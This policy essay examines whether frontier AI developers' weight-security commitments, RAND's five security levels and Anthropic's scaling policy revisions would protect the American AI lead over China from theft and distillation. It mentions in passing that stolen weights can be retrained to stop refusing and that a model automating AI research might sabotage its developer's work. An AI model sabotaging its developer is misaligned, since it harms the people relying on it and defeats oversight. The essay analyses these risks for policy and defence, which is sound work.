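# Model-Weight Security in Frontier Safety Frameworks and the Protection of the American Lead over China

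## Model weights, safety frameworks and security levels

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, on how they will handle dangerous abilities in their models. Nearly all of these frameworks include a promise to guard model weights against theft. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The companies say they guard the weights for safety, because a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon should be kept from people who would misuse it. The same protection could also help preserve the American lead over China, meaning the number of months by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. If a Chinese intelligence service copied the best American model, China would get for the price of a spying operation what an American company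 had spent billions to build, and the lead could shrink at once. Some people therefore defend weight security as the one safety measure that even opponents of restraint should want.

### What a copy is worth

A language model predicts the text that comes next by converting its input into numbers and combining them, through multiplication and addition, with a very large set of stored numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights slightly after each batch, so that the predictions slowly improve. After training, the weights contain what the model has learned. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centers, Thiergart (2025) described the weights as massive matrices that developers keep mostly in data centers but sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

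The weights of a frontier model (one at or near the best of its time) take up terabytes, which fit on a few ordinary hard drives. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that copying them is trivial for someone with unthrottled access. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organization RAND, argues that every hard-to-get ingredient of a model ends up in its weights: the computing power, the data and the improvements in training method. Anyone who wants the same model without stealing it needs all three. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), so GPT-4's training bill would have paid for about 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are for 2023 models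 and are long out of date, but the large gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it makes theft attractive.

The cost of a training run also excludes the failed experiments that came before it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That sum excluded all earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A thief avoids the cost of both the final run and the earlier failures. Because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, the owner may not notice the theft, and nobody can recall the copy.

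According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights still needs only the architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together, and the computing power to run the model. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights because it is a small piece of information that many employees have to know. A thief might also be able to infer it from the weights.

That list seems incomplete. Weights that take up terabytes do not fit in the memory of one chip, so the thief needs many chips working together, software to coordinate them, and engineers who know how to run such a system. A criminal gang might struggle with this, but a Chinese AI company that already serves its own large models has the engineers and the software, so its likely constraint is chips. The number it needs depends on the use. A few servers are enough to study the model or run it for a small team, while offering it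 to millions of customers or running thousands of copies to do AI research takes data centers.

The developer's safeguards are of no use once the weights are stolen. Some are outside the model, such as filters on the developer's servers that screen questions and answers, or staff who watch for suspicious accounts. The thief can run the model without them. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can train it to stop refusing. Thiergart considered this loss of safeguards a much greater harm than the loss of intellectual property.

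A rival can also copy American work without the weights by obtaining algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train and run models well. Some of the most valuable of these secrets are short enough to be overheard in a phone call. In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' comparison, stolen weights provide a working model immediately, while a stolen training method is useful only once someone with enough chips, data and engineering talent applies it, but it can then improve successive generations of models. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

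The remaining route is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A rival needs only a customer's access to do this, so securing the weights does not prevent it, just as it does not prevent methods from leaking. In a joint advisory, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, and say this is the core of the companies' development strategy.

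### Frameworks as if-then rules

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, gives the basic form of a framework's promise: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place. The promise is costly because the company also commits to delaying deployment if needed.

The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Other common thresholds concern cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The developer tests its models against these thresholds, usually before release and often during training.

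A model that reaches or approaches a threshold should have both deployment safeguards, which keep users from getting dangerous help from it, and security safeguards, which keep thieves from getting its weights. Each depends on the other. A chatbot's filter, for example, achieves little if the people it should stop can obtain the weights and run the model without it. A company needs deployment safeguards by the day of release, but a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, so OpenAI's framework, for one, calls for security controls while the model is still in development.

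Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and by December 2025 the evaluation group METR could compare twelve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found measures for weight security in eleven of them, but capability thresholds in METR's sense in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight.

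The frameworks remain mostly voluntary, although the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each developer writes its own.

The "then" in if-then commitments has also become less automatic than the formula suggests. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of its framework in February. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite, acknowledged a move away from "hard commitments". It noted that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but was responsible for the common impression that it had bound itself to pause alone under some conditions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argued that honesty about constraints was better than promises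 a company would not keep, but raised the concern that other developers would treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

A threshold measures how dangerous a model is, not how far it is ahead of anything in China. Danger and strategic value probably tend to rise together, since both come from general ability, but they can differ. A model could be worth billions to a Chinese competitor and still fall below every threshold, in which case the if-then rule would require no extra security. Conversely, an older model that gives no one a lead can still help someone build a weapon.

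### RAND's five security levels

A promise to secure model weights means little unless it specifies which attackers the security should stop. RAND's 2024 study provided a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software and bribery to a military takeover of the building. Experts then scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. The researchers based the security levels on those scores and further rounds of consultation.

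| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware security keys; outside security reviews |
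| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Access to weights only through a restricted software interface; approval by more than one person; an insider-threat program |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing; four independent layers of security |
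| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers of security |

Each level includes the controls of the levels below it. Several of these controls exploit the size of the weights, the one drawback they have for a thief. If hardware limits the flow of data out of a storage system to one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to leave, which gives defenders time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits can work without hurting legitimate use. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and exposes it only inside a protected part of the chip, had near-unanimous support as the next step, though RAND judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

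RAND's security levels first include insiders as a threat at SL3. An insider is an employee, contractor or partner whose legitimate access could be used to steal the weights, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system that has reached only SL2. The insider in RAND's definition of SL3 has good access but few resources, like a disgruntled researcher acting alone. A researcher whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited or threatened is harder to defend against, because the service can provide money and expertise. AI Frontiers describes how a top operation might work, with spymasters recruiting at every rank of the organization while hackers probe the network and a logistics team tampers with hardware on its way to the building.

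Each security level is defined by the kind of operation it should stop, and no level corresponds to a country. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that calls for SL5. The claim that a company is "secure against China" therefore has no fixed meaning, because it depends on how badly China wants that company's weights. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, told AI Frontiers that a national AI project would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, and gave China as the example.

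RAND offers its scale of security levels as a calibration tool and states that it is not a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The definitions reflect this disagreement. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacker it is designed to stop, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so, and RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. Strong controls in one place also do not make up for a gap in another, because one forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server lets an attacker bypass the rest.

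### The China objection to restraint

Critics who oppose restraint by American developers because it would help China catch up object most to the promise to delay or halt. They argue that Chinese developers would keep training while an American company waited for better safeguards, shrinking the lead by roughly the length of the pause. The dangerous capability would still arrive a few months later, under a government the critics trust less. On this view, unilateral restraint gives up an advantage and adds hardly any safety. Weight security seems to avoid this objection because it denies China the weights while letting the company keep training. AI Frontiers compares building systems with dangerous capabilities without adequate security to handing them to America's adversaries "on a silver platter". But weight security may also require some restraint, since RAND expects SL4 to demand considerably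 greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, which would slow the company's own researchers.

Whether the exception is real depends partly on evidence. Would secure weights preserve the lead if methods leak and competitors can train on a model's outputs? Are the frameworks meant to stop a top state attacker, meaning a national intelligence service that puts its best effort into one target? Do the people who oppose restraint on China grounds, and the US government, want more security? What have thieves and spies taken so far, and by which route? How well do the developers protect their weights, by their own account and in the judgment of outsiders? Could any company keep out a top state attacker at a cost it would accept? The answers bear on whether the frameworks require the security needed to protect a lead.

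## The argument that guarding weights preserves an American lead

It takes one sentence to claim that guarding weights keeps America ahead of China, but the claim rests on five premises, and the people who make it usually argue for only some of them:

1. The best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones.
2. That lead is worth having.
3. A theft of weights could erase all or most of it.
4. Better security can prevent the theft, or at least make it much less likely.
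5. The security costs less lead, by slowing American developers down, than it saves.

Someone can accept the first three and still think that guarding weights is hopeless, or that it costs too much.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of this argument in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Covino and Delaney, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, focused on unreleased models in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* (The Cipher Brief). In *America's Endangered AI* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), cybersecurity specialists Heiding and Inglis argued from the history of Chinese industrial espionage. Anthropic's essay *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case for the lead itself and describes two ways the competition with China could go.

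### What the lead is for

The argument depends on the size of the lead, for which seven months is a reasonable working figure. It is the low end of the 7 to 10 months that Covino and Delaney cited in 2025, and it fits the six to nine months that David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, gave in June 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, which reported Sacks's figure, also cited a Stanford index suggesting that Chinese models had largely closed the gap. If the index is right, most of the argument fails, because its first premise is that the United States has a lead to preserve.

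Anthropic wants democracies to build the most capable AI systems first because it expects AI to shift the military balance and to let governments repress people without needing many human enforcers. It cites the example of Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Instead, access to the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. In a case like this, even a six-month lead gives defenders time to repair their software before an opponent has the same tool.

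The other reason is safety, and people who make the competitiveness argument often make this one too. Anthropic argues that when Chinese developers are close behind, American companies feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safe, while a lead of one to two months would leave no margin.

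Some writers reject the second premise, or at least its urgency. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that China's public statements and behavior do not clearly suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and warns that it may feel compelled to try if the story of a race takes hold. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) asks whether a short technological lead is worth giving up safety oversight, and argues that racing without safeguards weakens national security. This second objection seems to matter little here, because it is aimed at people who would trade safety for speed, and weight security does not require that trade. The first objection is stronger, though a government with no interest in superintelligence could still find many military and commercial uses for a stolen model.

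### What a thief would take

Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that weights did not yet matter much, because stealing GPT-4 would not have helped China much without the knowledge of how to make it. He worried about a later model that could do the work of an AI researcher. If China stole that model just as AI began to improve itself quickly, it could immediately use copies of the model for AI research, even if it had been far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish." Both countries would then race through the most dangerous period with no margin for safety.

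Covino and Delaney argue that the main target is a company's unreleased models, including finished models still in testing and specialized models used for its own research. China could use such a model in military and cyber operations or to speed up AI research. It could also distill the model into smaller, cheaper ones, which Covino and Delaney call "take and transfer". They cite DeepSeek as evidence that the technique works, since the company moved reasoning abilities from its large R1 model into smaller models of its own.

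The focus on unreleased models makes sense because a Chinese company would gain more by stealing their weights than those of released models, though Covino and Delaney do not spell this out. The company can already distill a released model, so stealing its weights adds less. Nobody outside the developer can query an unreleased model. It is also ahead of anything the public can compare with Chinese models, so its theft could shorten the American lead by more months than published estimates of that lead imply.

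Heiding and Inglis rely on precedent. Chinese hackers broke into the Canadian telecommunications company Nortel in 2004 and took patents and know-how. Nortel declared bankruptcy in 2009, and the Chinese company Huawei moved into its markets. In 2011 the Chinese company Sinovel stole American Superconductor's control software for wind turbines. American Superconductor lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and stock value, and Sinovel later sold turbines containing the stolen software to the United States. Heiding and Inglis also cite a catalog of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024.

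These cases establish that China steals technology on a large scale and that its companies can profit from it. They are weaker evidence that a theft would erase a lead in AI. Nortel had other serious troubles, including an accounting scandal. Wind-turbine software stays useful for years, whereas the best AI model may be ordinary within a year. Heiding and Inglis say that the United States failed to protect its assets in all 300 cases, but that is close to true by definition, since a catalog of thefts leaves out the attempts that failed and therefore cannot show how often good security works.

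Anthropic's position differs from the others. It wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, more than any of the others claim the United States has now. It says Chinese developers have stayed close through talent and two workarounds: getting American chips through smuggling and foreign data centers, and distilling American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report, similarly finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic's recommendations are to tighten chip controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI; they do not include protecting weights from theft. Chhabra (2025) had similarly testified for the company before the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

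This omission is a bit surprising, since Anthropic has its own security standard for weights. Perhaps it left the subject out because the essay asks for government action and securing weights is the company's own job. Still, one of the most committed advocates of an American lead can make its case for 2028 without the third premise.

### Who could prevent it

On the fourth premise, the three versions of the argument that treat theft as a threat all hold that companies cannot protect the weights alone, but they differ on how much government involvement is needed. Aschenbrenner calls for the most. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after a crash program by a private company, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its first priority. Reducing the probability to single digits would take something like a government project, with isolated data centers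 guarded like military bases, researchers working in secure rooms, and security clearances for everyone.

Covino and Delaney ask for much less: intelligence agencies that warn developers about attacks, voluntary guidelines, and a federal agency responsible for helping the industry. These measures look modest given their remark that some experts think nobody can currently defend an internet-connected system against a state using commercial products. Heiding and Inglis fall in between. They want a single binding set of minimum controls for developers, covering weight storage, training systems and insider access, plus monitoring of data leaving a data center. They would also make federal contracts conditional on requiring several people to approve access to weights.

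Sella Nevo of RAND told AI Frontiers that most work at a developer does not require reading the full weights of its best model, so even the strictest level of security would apply mainly to small groups. But Nevo also said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet without risking that someone could extract the weights through it, which is a problem for any company that sells access to its models.

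The premise can hold without perfect security. Aschenbrenner wrote that American security "only" has to stay ahead of China's current effort, and he thought in 2024 that China did not yet take the prospect of superintelligence seriously enough to make its greatest effort. That may change, because the more loudly American officials and companies describe AI as decisive, the more reason Chinese intelligence has to treat it that way.

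If security cannot be made good enough, the third premise supports a different conclusion. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) starts from the same risk, that a capable state may steal weights despite strict precautions and close the gap at minimal cost. It uses that risk as an argument against racing to superintelligence, since a lead that the other side can copy is hardly worth pursuing.

### When security pays

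Aschenbrenner disagreed with people who argue that strict security would slow American developers too much. He argued that if every company accepted a 10% slowdown, the United States would keep its discoveries and still progress at 90% of full speed. Without security, it would progress at full speed but have no edge, because China would immediately take everything. He called the problem a tragedy of the commons, since a company that accepted the slowdown alone might fall behind its American competitors. He also thought that tightening security gradually would be less disruptive than a crackdown imposed later in an emergency.

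The comparison is fine as far as it goes, but it assumes that theft is certain without the security and impossible with it. A more general rule allows for the cases in between. Security pays when

*slowdown × length of the period < cut in the probability of theft × months of lead a theft would cost.*

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A 10% slowdown over 12 months shortens the lead by 1.2 months. Suppose a theft would erase the whole lead, using the working figure of seven months. Dividing 1.2 by 7 gives 0.17, so to break even, the security has to cut the probability of a theft during that year by about 17 percentage points, for example from 40% to 23%. In Aschenbrenner's extreme case the cut is 100 points, and the United States could accept a slowdown of up to 58% (seven months out of twelve) before security shortened the lead by more than it preserved.

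Security cannot remove more risk than there was to begin with. If the chance of theft was only 10%, even perfect security would not be worth 1.2 months.

The example also assumes that the seven months are lost permanently, which is doubtful. The American developer keeps improving its models after the theft, and Chinese developers would have matched the stolen model on their own seven months later. If the thief gains only the use of the model, the loss shrinks by a month every month and disappears after seven. A theft in the first five months of the year would then leave no loss at the end of the year, while a theft on the last day would leave all seven months. If the theft is equally likely to happen at any time in the year, the average loss remaining at the end is about two months. To justify the same slowdown, security would then have to achieve a very large cut in the probability of theft,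 59 percentage points.

| Assumption | Lead lost to the slowdown (months) | Lead lost to a theft (months) | Cut in theft probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.2 | 7 | 17 points |
| A theft costs 10 months | 1.2 | 10 | 12 points |
| The slowdown is 20% | 2.4 | 7 | 34 points |
| The thief lacks chips and gains half as much | 1.2 | 3.5 | 34 points |
| The stolen model goes out of date | 1.2 | 2.0 | 59 points |
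| China slows by half as much as the United States | 0.6 | 7 | 9 points |

The last row reflects a point from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for slowing AI development. When American companies slow down, Chinese companies have weaker models to distill or steal and worse algorithms to steal, so China slows down too. To the extent that China's progress depends on America's, slowing down for security reduces the American lead by less than it appears to.

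Whether a stolen model goes out of date makes the biggest difference in the table. The loss would never fade if the thieves stayed inside the network and took every new model as it was finished. A stolen model's going out of date would also matter much less if the model could help China build the next one, which is Aschenbrenner's scenario.

Another weakness of the rule is that it counts every month of lead as equally valuable. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that a lead of one or two months leaves no room for safety should fear losing the whole lead far more than losing a little of it. For that person, giving up 1.2 months for certain may be worthwhile even when the expected loss it prevents is smaller, much as people buy insurance that costs more than their expected loss.

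### Methods, chips and successors

One objection to guarding weights comes from the argument's best-known advocate, Aschenbrenner, who thought in 2024 that protecting algorithmic secrets was more urgent. He estimated that the secrets American developers would discover on the way to human-level AI could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power to whoever had them. Chip export controls, by comparison, perhaps tripled Chinese developers' computing costs. He thought failure to protect the secrets was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. As a historical example, he cited the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish his measurement of graphite. German physicists had made an error in their own measurement and, with nothing to check it against, turned to heavy water instead, which in Aschenbrenner's telling doomed their bomb project.

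Aschenbrenner replies to the fatalist that companies can keep such secrets. Perhaps only dozens of people at a developer need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail, and the company could vet and monitor them. Quantitative trading firms have the same problem, since an employee could give away a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet they keep their edge.

This reply only partly supports the case for weight security. Vetting staff, watching for insider threats and keeping hackers out of the network protect both weights and methods. Limits on how fast data can leave a storage system protect only the weights, because a method may fit in a few pages or in someone's head. A company could therefore protect its weights very well and still lose its methods, which Aschenbrenner considered most valuable.

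He predicted that American developers would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. Chinese developers have stayed close, but in May 2026 Anthropic, which had good reason to blame stolen secrets, attributed their success to talent, chips and distillation. Successful spying may have gone undetected, so this does not refute him, but it makes it hard to claim that stolen secrets were the main way Chinese developers kept up.

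The second difficulty is that China is short of chips, so it would gain less from a stolen model. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces just 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Kahl, in Foreign Affairs, estimates that American companies now have roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies 10%. Stealing weights would not reduce this American advantage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research organization Forethought, concludes that America's real advantage is computing power, at about nine to one. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

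Aschenbrenner expected China to overcome this, because it might build power plants and data centers faster than the United States. A theft that only brought China level could then be enough for it to win. Given the chip figures above, that now looks a long way off. Covino and Delaney give a more convincing reply, which is that a stolen model can be distilled into smaller ones that need fewer chips to run, so theft becomes a way around the export controls.

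The chip shortage limits what a thief can do with a stolen model, but it also makes theft more tempting, because training a frontier model from scratch is what a developer without enough chips finds hardest. If Washington follows Anthropic's advice and closes the other two routes, stealing weights will be one of the few that remain. If the lead grows to 12 or 24 months as a result, a theft will put a larger lead at risk. Chip controls therefore seem to strengthen the case for weight security, although Anthropic's essay does not draw that conclusion.

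The third difficulty is that weights do not include the method for training a successor. A developer that steals a finished model still lacks the data, failed experiments and judgment that went into it. This was a good reason to worry less about theft in 2024, but it is a weaker one now because models have begun to do AI research. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). A developer that steals such a model still lacks part of the training method, but it can use the model to help work out the rest.

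The assistant still needs chips to run experiments on. Parrack estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research roughly 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. If a theft brought the two level and nothing else changed, the Chinese company would take a year to make the progress that the American company makes in a little over six months. By the end of that year, the American company would again be nearly six months ahead. Both the estimate and this calculation are rough, but they suggest that the lead would come back. Aschenbrenner's fear would then be justified only if the months before the lead returned were decisive, as he believed they would be.

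### Time for caution

People who care mainly about safety want to use the lead to slow development down. If an American company is seven months ahead, it could stop for six months to study a dangerous model and still be one month ahead when it resumed. But if China stole the model on the first day of the pause, the two sides would be level, and the American company would be six months behind when it resumed, assuming Chinese developers kept working at the same pace. Parrack calls a lead "functionally illusory" if China can erase much or all of it overnight by distillation or theft. On this view, a developer can slow down without falling behind only if its work cannot be stolen in the meantime.

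That seems right for a pause that begins after the dangerous model exists, because the weights are already on the company's servers and each week of delay gives thieves more time to steal them. A pause before training creates no new weights to steal. Anthropic chose this kind of pause in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company delayed the main training run of its next model until January, primarily to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends). Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

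Here the order is reversed, and the company slows down to become secure. Parrack recommends the same for the whole country. He argues that a slower pace would allow time to protect American developers against espionage, and that nobody can rely on the lead without that protection. He thinks American computing power makes this possible, because the United States could match China's speed of research with a fraction of its own chips and devote much of the rest to safety and security.

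A pause in training may also shorten the lead by far less than the length of the pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement. The result still supports the fifth premise, although it is disappointing for safety.

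Weight security doesn't oblige anyone to use the lead this way. A company whose models are safe from theft could instead go faster, knowing that it will keep whatever it builds. American companies also compete with each other, and Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone may therefore fall behind an American competitor, even if the country has a lead over China. This is why Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. He believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

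Amodei still rules out a complete halt to development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but that developers must still slow down enough to be safe. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei answers the China objection by saying the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees on this point.

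Lifland thinks the advantage is far too small. He thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and a lead of months would not allow that, however well the companies guard it. He wants a pause followed by a serious attempt at an agreement with China. A secured lead could help or hinder such an agreement. Anthropic holds that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow down under a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should press for a mutual deal.

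## What the frameworks require and which attackers they cover

Security that AI companies adopt to prevent catastrophes can also protect the American lead, but only if it is strong enough to stop Chinese intelligence and the companies apply it to the models China would most want. Both conditions depend on the wording of the security clauses, which differs a good deal from company to company. Anthropic has rewritten its clauses several times.

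### The attackers Anthropic promised to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally prescribed specific security measures for dangerous models. In October 2024 the company replaced them with the result it had to achieve, so that it could change its methods without changing the policy. The ASL-3 Security Standard in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal a model's weights. To claim that it meets the standard, Anthropic has to map the likely threats, control access to the weights, check its software and hardware suppliers, monitor its systems and have outside experts attack them. It expected this to require 5–10% of its employees.

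"Most attackers" here means those Anthropic committed to stopping: hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, its own employees (with a large exception), and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded state programs that target it specifically, whether through new methods of attack or by compromising an insider, and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. A Chinese operation to steal the weights of Anthropic's best model would almost by definition target Anthropic specifically, so the standard does not cover it.

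Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm, and it planned to confirm this with further testing. That makes sense for biological weapons, because the ASL-3 threshold is the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make one, and a government with its own laboratories gains little from such help. But the reasoning does not address the worry that China will catch up.

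The ASL-3 standard has a large exception for insiders. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On May 14, Anthropic broadened the exclusion to all insiders compromised by a state and all "sophisticated" insiders. The policy defines sophistication by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request it for a limited time, while a basic insider is an employee with no access. Among employees, the standard therefore covers only those who would have to break in to reach the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop an employee with good access, so ASL-3 requires less than SL3 on this point.

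Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog reproduced in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For weapons, it was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets a model to ignore its safety training) is more likely to cause that than theft, and the few employees capable of stealing the weights add little to the risk. For models that automate AI research, the concern at this level was that the model itself would sabotage the company's work, which it could do without being stolen.

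The argument about weapons is reasonable but has a gap. An employee who stole the weights could publish them, and then anyone with enough hardware could run the model without safeguards. Anthropic would presumably answer that very few employees could do this and hardly any would want to. That may well be true, but it would only make the theft less likely, and the damage would still be very large if it happened.

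The argument fails altogether for the American lead. The risk of a biological attack grows with the number of people who have the model, but the lead can disappear when a single government gets it, and one recruited employee could be enough for that. Anthropic put the ASL-3 standard into force later the same month, so it had to meet the narrower definition.

Version 2.2 also made a much stronger commitment for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, which Anthropic defined as roughly two years of progress in one. Such a model would require at least an "ASL-4" security standard, which would protect against weight theft by state-level adversaries, and Anthropic expected that it might need something stronger. If Anthropic could not secure a model to the ASL-3 level even by interim measures, it would delete the weights and would not train models of equal or greater ability until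 it met the standard.

On paper, this came close to what a critic concerned with the race against China should want, because Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model that speeds up AI research. But Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 security would require. It also reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

### From a promise to a recommendation

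Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, keeps this division. Protection against states is now among the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. It says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

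The reason it gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to put protections in place while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This closely resembles the China objection to restraint, with other AI companies in place of China. The argument is an odd one to apply to security against theft, which critics focused on the AI race usually treat as the one precaution that does not help competitors. Anthropic probably applies it there because SL4 would slow its own researchers enough to matter.

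The commitments Anthropic still makes on its own are modest where state attackers are concerned. It will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that automate research, it promises to fund "moonshot" projects that explore unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also promises to log all critical AI development work on these models and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behavior by insiders. These promises would not oblige Anthropic to hold back a model that it could not protect from a state.

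It is unclear how much the change weakened security. The earlier commitment may have had little value, because nobody had specified the standard and RAND doubted that anyone could yet meet it in full. If so, Anthropic was right to give it up openly. Still, the present policy gives the company less reason than version 2.2 did to solve the problem before building the model.

Even the recommendation falls a little short of its own goal. For automated research, Anthropic wants a developer to argue that stealing the weights would not make any group, "including those backed by top-tier states", significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But the recommended level, SL4, is RAND's level for the standard operations of leading state agencies. Stealing a model that can do AI research by itself would surely be one of China's highest priorities, and RAND's level for operations of that priority is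 SL5.

Anthropic recommends that developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Actors bound by such a regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. Suppose a treaty held American and Chinese developers to the same safeguards, with inspectors to enforce them. A Chinese company that stole an American model would then have to guard and restrict it as strictly as its owner did, so the theft would add little danger. An American company could therefore plan its security around criminals and governments outside the treaty.

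This condition is sensible for safety, and could even help bring about an agreement by making membership less demanding, but it doesn't make sense for protecting the lead, because the Chinese company would still have the model even under a treaty. It has no practical effect today, since no such regime exists and China remains among the attackers to plan for. Anthropic has kept it unchanged since February.

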